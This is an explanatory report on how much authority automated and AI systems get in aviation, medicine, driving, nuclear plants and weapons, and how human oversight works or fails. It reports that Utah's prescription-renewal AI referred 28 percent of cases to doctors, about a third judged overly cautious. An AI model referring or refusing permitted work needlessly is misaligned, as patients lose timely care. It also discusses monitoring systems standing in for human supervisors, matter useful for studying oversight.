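| 2A | Acts automatically to help with the person's goal | Oversees it and can override |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Oversees it, can override and remains mainly responsible |
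| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Supervises from a distance and steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None during the operation |

These levels describe only the AI's authority, so EASA combines them with a separate rating of how much harm a failure could do. An AI that suggests radio frequencies and one that suggests how to handle an engine fire might both be at level 1B, but the second would need much stronger evidence.

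In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for requirements at levels 1 and 2, and a second one, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that also covers level 3, with comments due by 12 August. Concept papers are not binding, but EASA says companies are already applying the first two papers in certification projects through special conditions.

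At level 3A, the person steps in only when the system raises an alert. This protects against problems that the system detects but not against those it misses, which cause omission errors. The draft also allows "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human supervisor. The independent system could work faster than a person, and boredom would not affect it. But if both systems were trained on similar data, they might fail in the same situations.

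The draft also proposes giving credit for accidents that AI prevents. When certifying a system, regulators have traditionally considered only what happens when it fails, which puts a device like the F-16's ground-avoidance system at a disadvantage. Under the proposal, an AI that made flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

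EASA's conference paper also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It asks regulators to check whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. But for tools used by approved aviation organisations, it suggests that software may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. That exemption is safe only if the checking is independent, and people who see a machine's answer first often fail to check it independently.

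The FAA, the US regulator, published a roadmap in 2024 that separates AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use, because tests of a fixed system remain valid for longer. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses and move to more critical ones as experience grows. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. EASA, by contrast, refers to human-AI "teaming", although both agencies want to proceed gradually. US airline rules still require at least two pilots.

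### Why aviation could do this

Most automated functions in aviation have narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. TCAS has to keep two aircraft apart, and engineers can calculate whether a climb will do that, regardless of why either aircraft is there. A benefits system, by contrast, has to decide whether a payment counts as income, which may depend on a family arrangement that isn't in any record.

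Pilots can also practise responding to rare failures in simulators, where researchers can observe them. The 737 MAX shows that the value of a simulator test depends on how accurately it reproduces the failure. But few other organisations could run even an imperfect test, because they have no realistic copy of the workplace in which to simulate a failure. The benefits agency would have to build one from old files and recorded telephone calls.

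When something goes wrong, flight recorders preserve what happened, and independent investigators publish what they find. Airlines and regulators also collect *incident reports* from crews, often with protection for those who admit mistakes, so they can learn from near misses as well as crashes. The reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS, and the international rules had not changed by the time of the collision. Reporting is also incomplete. Nobody systematically records partial incapacitation, and the three federations say that crews at operators in many regions are reluctant to report problems, including fatigue.

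A plane crash is impossible to overlook, but a wrongful suspension of benefits may go unnoticed if the claimant doesn't appeal. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so they have a strong reason to report a system they don't trust. A caseworker loses no money when the system makes a mistake, and reporting it may only put her further behind in her work.

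## How has medicine set the level?

In medicine, a device's level of automation depends first on what its manufacturer says it is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this the intended use. It covers who will use the device, on which patients and for which decision, and the manufacturer must supply evidence for that use. The same image-reading algorithm could reach hospitals as a sorting tool, an advisory tool or a system that diagnoses alone, but it would have to pass different tests for each use.

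### From sorting the queue to diagnosing alone

FDA has separate categories for software that reads medical images:

| What the software does | What it leaves to the doctor | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the queue and alerts doctors to urgent scans | Reading every scan, with no marks to help | Doctors get to urgent scans sooner |
| Marks suspicious spots | Reading the whole image and interpreting the marks | Doctors read more accurately with it |
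| Assesses how suspicious a lesion looks | Deciding on the diagnosis and treatment | Doctors read more accurately with it |
| Screens for an eye disease alone | Acting on the result | The software itself is accurate |

The rule for sorting software, as FindLaw reproduces it, forbids the software from removing a case from the queue. Ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases", so if the software misses a brain bleed, a radiologist should still read the scan in its turn. Software that marks spots may not replace the radiologist's review. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* leaves diagnosis and treatment to the clinical user of software that assesses lesions.

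A product's intended use limits what its manufacturer may claim, but does less to limit how doctors use it. Moving some scans up the queue makes the others wait longer. A busy radiologist may also start to treat a scan without an alert as probably normal, which makes omission errors more likely even though she still reads every scan.

### Advice that escapes regulation

In 2016, Congress exempted from device regulation some software that advises doctors. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines. It must advise health professionals, not patients. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

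The last condition excludes urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for an independent review. FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from blood pressure and smoking history, but it regulates the same software as a device if it predicts a heart attack within 24 hours. The agency gives automation bias as a reason, noting that people rely more on automated suggestions when short of time.

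The 2026 guidance is more permissive about single recommendations. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the 2022 version required software to offer more than one option. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. On the Sheridan and Verplank scale, this lets unregulated software move from offering a list (levels 2 and 3) to suggesting one action (level 4).

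Cooley complains that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace article from 2004. The experiments with planted wrong advice provide newer evidence and also cast doubt on the exemption, which relies on doctors to check the basis for a recommendation when they can. FDA suggests only that developers may need usability tests "in some cases", so software can avoid FDA review because of a human check that nobody has measured.

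### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a diagnostic screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks the images for diabetic retinopathy. It then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

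Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. For comparison, a specialist reading centre judged more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes. Among the 819 participants with both results, the software detected 87.2 percent of those with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 percent of those without it (its specificity). The targets set in advance were 85 and 82.5 percent.

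At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software finds 87 and misses 13. It also refers 84 healthy people, so about half of its referrals are unnecessary. An all-clear is wrong about 1.6 percent of the time.

Such error rates would be unacceptable for a decision to operate, but errors in this screening are usually easy to correct. A healthy person referred by mistake loses some time at an eye clinic. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so next year's test has a good chance of detecting it in a patient the software missed. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so the alternative to the software is often no examination. Requiring an eye specialist to approve every result would remove much of the benefit of giving patients an answer during the visit.

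*K203629* (Innolitics, 2021), the record of a later clearance, restricts the system to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to one model of camera. The system does not screen for glaucoma, which an eye specialist might notice during the same examination, so a patient could mistake "no retinopathy" for "healthy eyes".

The company has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems must accept this liability and carry suitable insurance.

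### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, a system that goes further in one respect. When it is highly confident that a chest X-ray shows nothing wrong, it writes the final report without referring the patient to anyone. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. At a new hospital, Oxipit plans to run the software on old X-rays first, then have radiologists check its reports, and only then let it report alone.

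Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of this arrangement using X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Experienced chest radiologists reread the images to set the standard for comparison. The software flagged 99.1 percent of the abnormal X-rays, whereas the hospitals' original reports identified 72.3 percent. Radiologists sometimes leave old or harmless findings out of their reports, so the gap probably exaggerates how much they overlooked.

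The software would have reported only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays by itself. It would also have cleared ten abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. About 8 percent of its autonomous reports would have been wrong, even though it flagged over 99 percent of the abnormal X-rays. The error rate was this high because 72 percent of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. At a clinic for routine health checks, where most X-rays are normal, the software would save more work and its all-clears would be more reliable.

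### One reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed only one. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

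Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, which comes from an earlier report on the trial.

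| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with AI support and did 44 percent less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The estimated 12 percent reduction in interval cancers has a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 20 percent would be acceptable, so the trial showed that the new method was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. Headlines that AI "cuts" these cancers therefore go too far. There were fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 compared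 with 48), but the researchers present this as a description, not a tested result.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm. The trial's results don't yet distinguish the two kinds, and both raise sensitivity, which is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening.

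MASAI also doesn't show that software can replace radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It can't separate the effect of using software to choose the number of readers from the effect of using it to mark suspicious areas. The savings would be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

### Should the last reader go?

Some evidence favours more automation than MASAI used. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women published in 2023, AI alone led to the detection of 246 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Radiologists still discussed the suspicious cases before recalling anyone, so under "AI alone" the software cleared women but did not recall them.

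Supporters point to the shortage of radiologists. In the announcement of the MASAI results, quoted by AJMC, Gommers said the findings could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload, leaving them more time for other tasks and perhaps shortening waiting times. Developers of autonomous systems want the same benefit without requiring a human reader. The break-even calculation partly supports them, because cancer is so rare among the lowest-risk mammograms that a radiologist has few errors to correct and many healthy women she could recall by mistake.

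Radiologists' societies have been cautious about autonomy but have not ruled it out. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA in 2020 that it was too early for autonomous AI in radiology. In a 2024 statement, five societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand discussed how to monitor AI tools and judge whether they are suitable for autonomous use. Radiologists have jobs to protect, but they can also notice problems that the software was not designed to find. If they stop reading normal images, they may also lose some of the skill they need for difficult ones, although the colonoscopy studies give conflicting evidence about how likely this is.

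The AMA is stricter about AI that practises medicine alone. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that such systems must meet the same high standards as humans and that he doubts they can, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

Patients' answers about medical AI depend on what they are asked. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment, but 65 percent said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. Patients also have different amounts to lose from automation. A woman whose mammogram now gets two readers would lose a safeguard if AI replaced a reader, while someone with diabetes who never sees an eye specialist would gain a test.

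### Shocks and insulin

Medical devices acted on their own long before they could read scans. Surgeons first implanted an automatic defibrillator in a patient in 1980, and FDA approved the device in 1985. It monitors the heart and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, without human approval. During ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, the patient loses consciousness within seconds. Without a shock, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent each minute, so there is no time for a person to review the decision.

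These devices also give unnecessary shocks, which are painful and can be harmful. In one large trial, about one patient in nine received one. Changing the settings can reduce the problem. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, programming the devices to respond only to faster heart rates reduced the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79 percent and the risk of death by 55 percent. As with the F-16's ground-avoidance system, the automation was safer when it intervened less readily. Doctors exercise their judgement when they choose the settings, long before any emergency.

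Most defibrillators in stations and airports will deliver a shock only if they detect a suitable heart rhythm and a bystander then presses a button. The bystander is there to make sure that nobody is touching the patient, not to check the diagnosis, which she couldn't do.

Insulin pumps have automated dosing in steps. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much can cause unconsciousness or death. In 2013, the FDA approved a pump that stopped delivering insulin when a sensor showed low blood sugar. In 2016, it approved one that also adjusted the background dose every five minutes, while the user still entered meals. Later pumps added automatic correction doses.

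Brown and colleagues (2019) tested one of these later systems in a six-month trial with 168 people. Those using it kept their blood sugar in the target range 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those who used a sensor and made their own adjustments. After statistical adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 more hours a day in the target range.

A user could not approve all 288 of an insulin pump's daily adjustments, especially while asleep. Each adjustment is small, and the pump can correct it after the next sensor reading. The pump also has dose limits and returns to a preset rate if it loses the sensor signal. The user enters what the sensor can't detect in advance, such as an upcoming meal.

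### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions on its own, even though a renewal is less urgent than stopping a cardiac arrest and a doctor usually has time to review it. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot with the company Doctronic after waiving its rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. A chatbot confirms the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

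The pilot covers about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* prohibits the AI from starting a new treatment, changing an existing one or handling controlled substances.

#### Shrinking the human review

Utah's pilot program for AI prescription renewals reduces doctors' review in stages. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before they take effect and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, with random checks after that. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a first stage of 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that doctors will check only 10 percent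 of cases in the second stage.

These differences affect how strong the pilot's evidence can be. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no dangerous error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. Another 1,000 checks without an error would lower that limit to about 0.24 percent, but a 10 percent sample would lower it only to about 0.9 percent. A single total also provides little evidence about drugs that few patients take.

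In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations. It referred the other 28 percent to a doctor, who considered the referral overly cautious 31 percent of the time. For every 1,000 requests, that makes about 65 recommended renewals that a doctor questioned and 87 referrals that a doctor considered overly cautious.

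A second doctor looked at the cases in which the first wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. This method favors the AI, because a second review of only the renewals the first doctor hadn't approved can only raise the approval rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, working from information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have known to question the renewal. The state has started an independent review.

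After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone might deliberately exploit, although the office thinks typical users face little risk. The office also said there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. The Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a doctor still had to approve every recommended renewal in October.

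#### The objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Its chairman told the Associated Press that members had learned of the pilot from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The board argues that renewing a prescription is a medical decision because it gives a doctor the chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new drug interactions. The state replied that doctors were reviewing every recommendation, but this doesn't answer the concern about the pilot's later stages. The state has since removed two drugs from the list.

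Doctronic's founders argue that patients often miss medicine because renewals are hard to get, and that the AI makes more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that the AI notices what a good doctor would. The company also told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, but planning urgent care treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

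The FDA's role is unclear. Its guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, which seems to cover a chatbot that renews prescriptions without a doctor. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, which states regulate. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

Utah has meanwhile approved an app from Nolla Health that can write first prescriptions for acne. It launched on 5 October 2026 and covers eight creams, gels and similar treatments. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews prescriptions before the app issues them. For the next 400, a doctor reviews them weekly, after the app issues them. From then on, a doctor reviews at least 10 percent of prescriptions monthly. This time the company met the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the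 board will oversee the reviews.

### What the cases have in common

The established autonomous systems have narrow tasks. IDx-DR checks for one disease, and an implanted defibrillator checks for a few dangerous heart rhythms. Deciding whether a prescription is safe to renew is a broader task than it sounds, even with only 190 drugs to consider, because the answer can depend on a pregnancy, another illness or a medicine that the patient forgot to mention. The acne app's task is broader in one sense, since it starts treatment, but its mistakes are less dangerous because it can prescribe only skin treatments.

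*A clear referral route* lets a system stay within its abilities. IDx-DR sends positive results to eye specialists, ChestLink passes doubtful X-rays to radiologists, and Doctronic has doctors on call. None of them can give a patient a final refusal, unlike the systems some health insurers use to issue automated denials. But if ChestLink classifies an abnormal X-ray as normal, the patient is not referred to a radiologist.

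The cases differ more in how well anyone has measured them. IDx-DR had to match an independent specialist standard, and MASAI followed women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. Doctronic's published results mostly measure whether its own doctors agree with it. A better test would have independent doctors interview some of the same patients without seeing the AI's notes, and then follow the patients to see who was harmed.

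*Liability* is the least consistent of the four. IDx-DR's maker accepts it. For implanted defibrillators, a 2008 US Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, bars many state-law claims by patients over devices that have passed FDA's strictest review. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the standard of a doctor. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, finds its contract with Utah unclear about who is accountable for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even when no clinician has written them. That clinician could become the "liability sponge" that Elish and Hwang describe, unless she has the time and authority to stop a bad prescription.

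## What happens when there is little time or no way to undo the act?

A short deadline is a reason to let a machine act alone, because a person may not respond in time, but if the act can't be undone, that is a reason to make the machine wait for a person. These reasons conflict when a decision is both urgent and irreversible, as when a missile approaches a ship. The conflict is easier to resolve if the machine can do something safe while it waits. A car can usually stop and a reactor can shut down, but doing nothing about the missile may kill the ship's crew.

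### When the driver has to take over

The car industry describes automation with a scale from an engineering society, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021):

| Level | What the system does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
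| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and can reach a safe stop alone | Passenger |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical driver could | Passenger |

The levels of driving automation describe the role the design gives the person, whether or not she performs it. A driver who ignores the road at level 2 still counts as the driver, so the level doesn't show whether supervision works. The scale also leaves out automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, as a fighter jet's ground-collision avoidance system does.

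Level 2 driving automation requires constant attention from a driver with little to do, which encourages complacency. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that drivers' minds wander even without a phone to distract them, and that regaining awareness of the traffic can take longer than an emergency allows.

At level 3, the driver may look away, but she then needs time to take over. A car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) covers 300 metres in a ten-second handover. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers in simulator tests took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, or 57 to 771 metres at that speed. There was no emergency, so the slowest drivers may have been in no hurry. But *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that drivers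 busy with another task responded more slowly and less predictably, and level 3 exists to let drivers do other things. A system that allows only for the average handover would leave many drivers short of time.

International rules for level 3 therefore require the car to keep driving during the handover and to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. According to *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, these rules first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. A car that can operate longer without its driver is closer to level 4.

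Mercedes-Benz was the first manufacturer to meet the international requirements, in December 2021, but has since dropped its level 3 system from new versions of its large saloons. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company blamed weak demand and high costs, and that its technology chief said the system worked in too few conditions to offer customers enough benefit. The company still plans a new level 3 version, but it is now promoting a level 2 system that also works in cities. Drivers using the level 2 system have to keep watching the road, as Bierenkoven notes in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. The car will therefore do more of the driving in more places, but its safety will depend on continuous human supervision.

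#### Looking without reacting

Cameras and reminders can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but that may not prevent a crash. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. After half an hour of nearly faultless automated driving, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither reminders nor instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes.

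Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act. The rate could be lower on a public road, because people on a test track may assume that nobody has put anything dangerous in their way. But it could also be higher after months of ordinary use, because the drivers had only half an hour to build up trust. The researchers recommend systems that either don't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that she is still driving.

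Another option is to reverse the roles and have the computer monitor the person. A team including de Winter, of Delft University of Technology, studied a design in which the person drives and an eye tracker activates the automation if she becomes distracted.

#### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 mph, about 20 metres a second, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's official investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.

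Uber's system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within the system's braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and to rely on the operator to respond instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

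The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But they also called her distraction a typical effect of complacency, which Uber had done too little to counter. The company had removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked its video recordings of operators.

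The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. She was not fully a "liability sponge", or what Elish also calls a "moral crumple zone" in a paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, because she had a real chance to prevent the death. But Uber could have foreseen that some operators would stop watching. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking available, which works even when nobody is paying attention.

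#### Advice from a distance

Remote staff cannot take over a driverless taxi quickly enough in a sudden emergency, because video takes time to reach them and they need more time to understand it. Services such as Waymo therefore use remote staff as advisers. SAE International defines remote assistance as giving information or advice to a car that continues to do all the driving. For example, a car might stop for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant might tell it that the object is an empty bag. The assistant has time to look because the car has already stopped.

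This arrangement can fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to so many dark traffic lights that their requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars blocked streets.

Stopping also isn't always safe. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, another taxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The car stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a problem, but the car did not detect that she was underneath it.

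### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear engineers decide in advance which emergencies are too fast for people to handle. If a cooling pipe breaks, automatic systems insert the control rods within seconds and start emergency pumps. Designers in many countries follow a rule that these systems must cope without operator action for a set period, often 30 minutes. The British nuclear regulator expects automatic protection against faults that develop in less time than that. The AP1000, a newer American reactor design, can keep its core cool for 72 hours after most accidents without operator action.

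The operators need the time to find out what has happened, because a single fault can set off hundreds of alarms. Designers can test whether a task is suitable for a person with a simple comparison:

time available > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act

A person should have a task only if she can notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out with some time to spare. Suppose a cooling tank runs dry after 50 minutes, and operators need up to 30 minutes to diagnose the fault and open a valve to refill it. They can have the task, because they would have at least 20 minutes to spare. If the tank runs dry after 15 minutes, the valve should open automatically. Uber's design failed this test because it made the operator responsible for emergencies, and the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

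Giving operators time doesn't stop them from intervening too early. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically and correctly about two minutes into an accident. Within a few minutes, operators cut back the flow because a misleading water level made them think the system was overfilling. The core partly melted. British guidance now says that staff should be able to start a safety system but not cancel it while it is acting correctly.

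People are still essential for problems that unfold slowly and that designers did not foresee. After a tsunami disabled most of the power supplies at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, workers improvised for days, using car batteries to power instruments and fire engines to pump water.

### Who decides to fire?

Air defences have deadlines as short as those in driving, but often no safe way to wait. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both people aboard. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found several causes, including a fault in the jet's identification equipment and classification rules that were too broad because they covered many kinds of missile from around the world, when the battery needed to recognise only Iraq's.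 Someone could have narrowed the rules before the war, when there was time to think.

#### The American directive

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve each strike, though people often read it that way. If it did, weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would be forbidden, but the directive allows for them by requiring senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review.

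The United States told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term. It argued that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. Critics argue that this leaves too much to the machine. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A commander may therefore have judged the mission without judging the particular attack.

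Requiring a person to approve each strike would not guarantee much judgement either. The Straits Times warns that when software cuts targeting decisions from hours to minutes or seconds, it is doubtful that people have much control. The West Point cadets sometimes abandoned a correct identification after receiving wrong advice, in an exercise where nobody could get hurt.

#### Nuclear launch

Governments have made firmer commitments about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use them. These are political statements with no provision for inspection, and Russia has not made a comparable commitment.

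A leader with only a few minutes to decide depends on the warning system, so human oversight matters in informing the decision as well as in making it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A person who saw only the computer's conclusion that an attack was under way, and not the number of missiles, might not have had that reason to doubt it.

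Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves little time for a human to decide whether to retaliate. But a country whose submarines can survive an attack doesn't have to retaliate before the first missiles land, so it can wait to see whether the attack is real. A mistaken launch can't be undone, so it makes sense to give a human more time to decide.

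### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. The Japan Times (2021) reported that countries including the United States and Japan had blocked progress towards binding rules at the five-yearly review conference in 2021.

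The latest conference began with better prospects. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from a draft by the convention's expert group. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

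The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will instead spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, says that Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States also did not support binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". But campaigners considered it another two-year delay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

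#### Should there be a binding rule?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that existing law requires judgements a machine may not be able to make. An attacker has to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. These judgements depend on circumstances that can change after someone activates the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts the predictable path of a bullet with the unpredictable behaviour of an autonomous weapon. Supporters also fear that nobody will answer for unlawful killings and that armed groups will acquire the weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations say governments should act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

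Opponents reply that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and prohibit indiscriminate attacks. The United States has argued that automation could make strikes more precise and so spare civilians. Some defences must also react faster than a person can. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because a software change could remove a drone's need for human approval. States that kept the rules would then be at a disadvantage against states that cheated.

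The need for speed is a weak argument against the Red Cross's proposed rule, which would ban unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people, but only restrict others. A ship could still have automatic defences against missiles. The claim about precision is hard to judge because public information often doesn't show how far people took part in a particular attack. Verification is the most serious practical problem. The ban on blinding lasers suggests that a treaty can discourage a weapon without inspections, but armies had less to gain from them than they do from autonomous drones.

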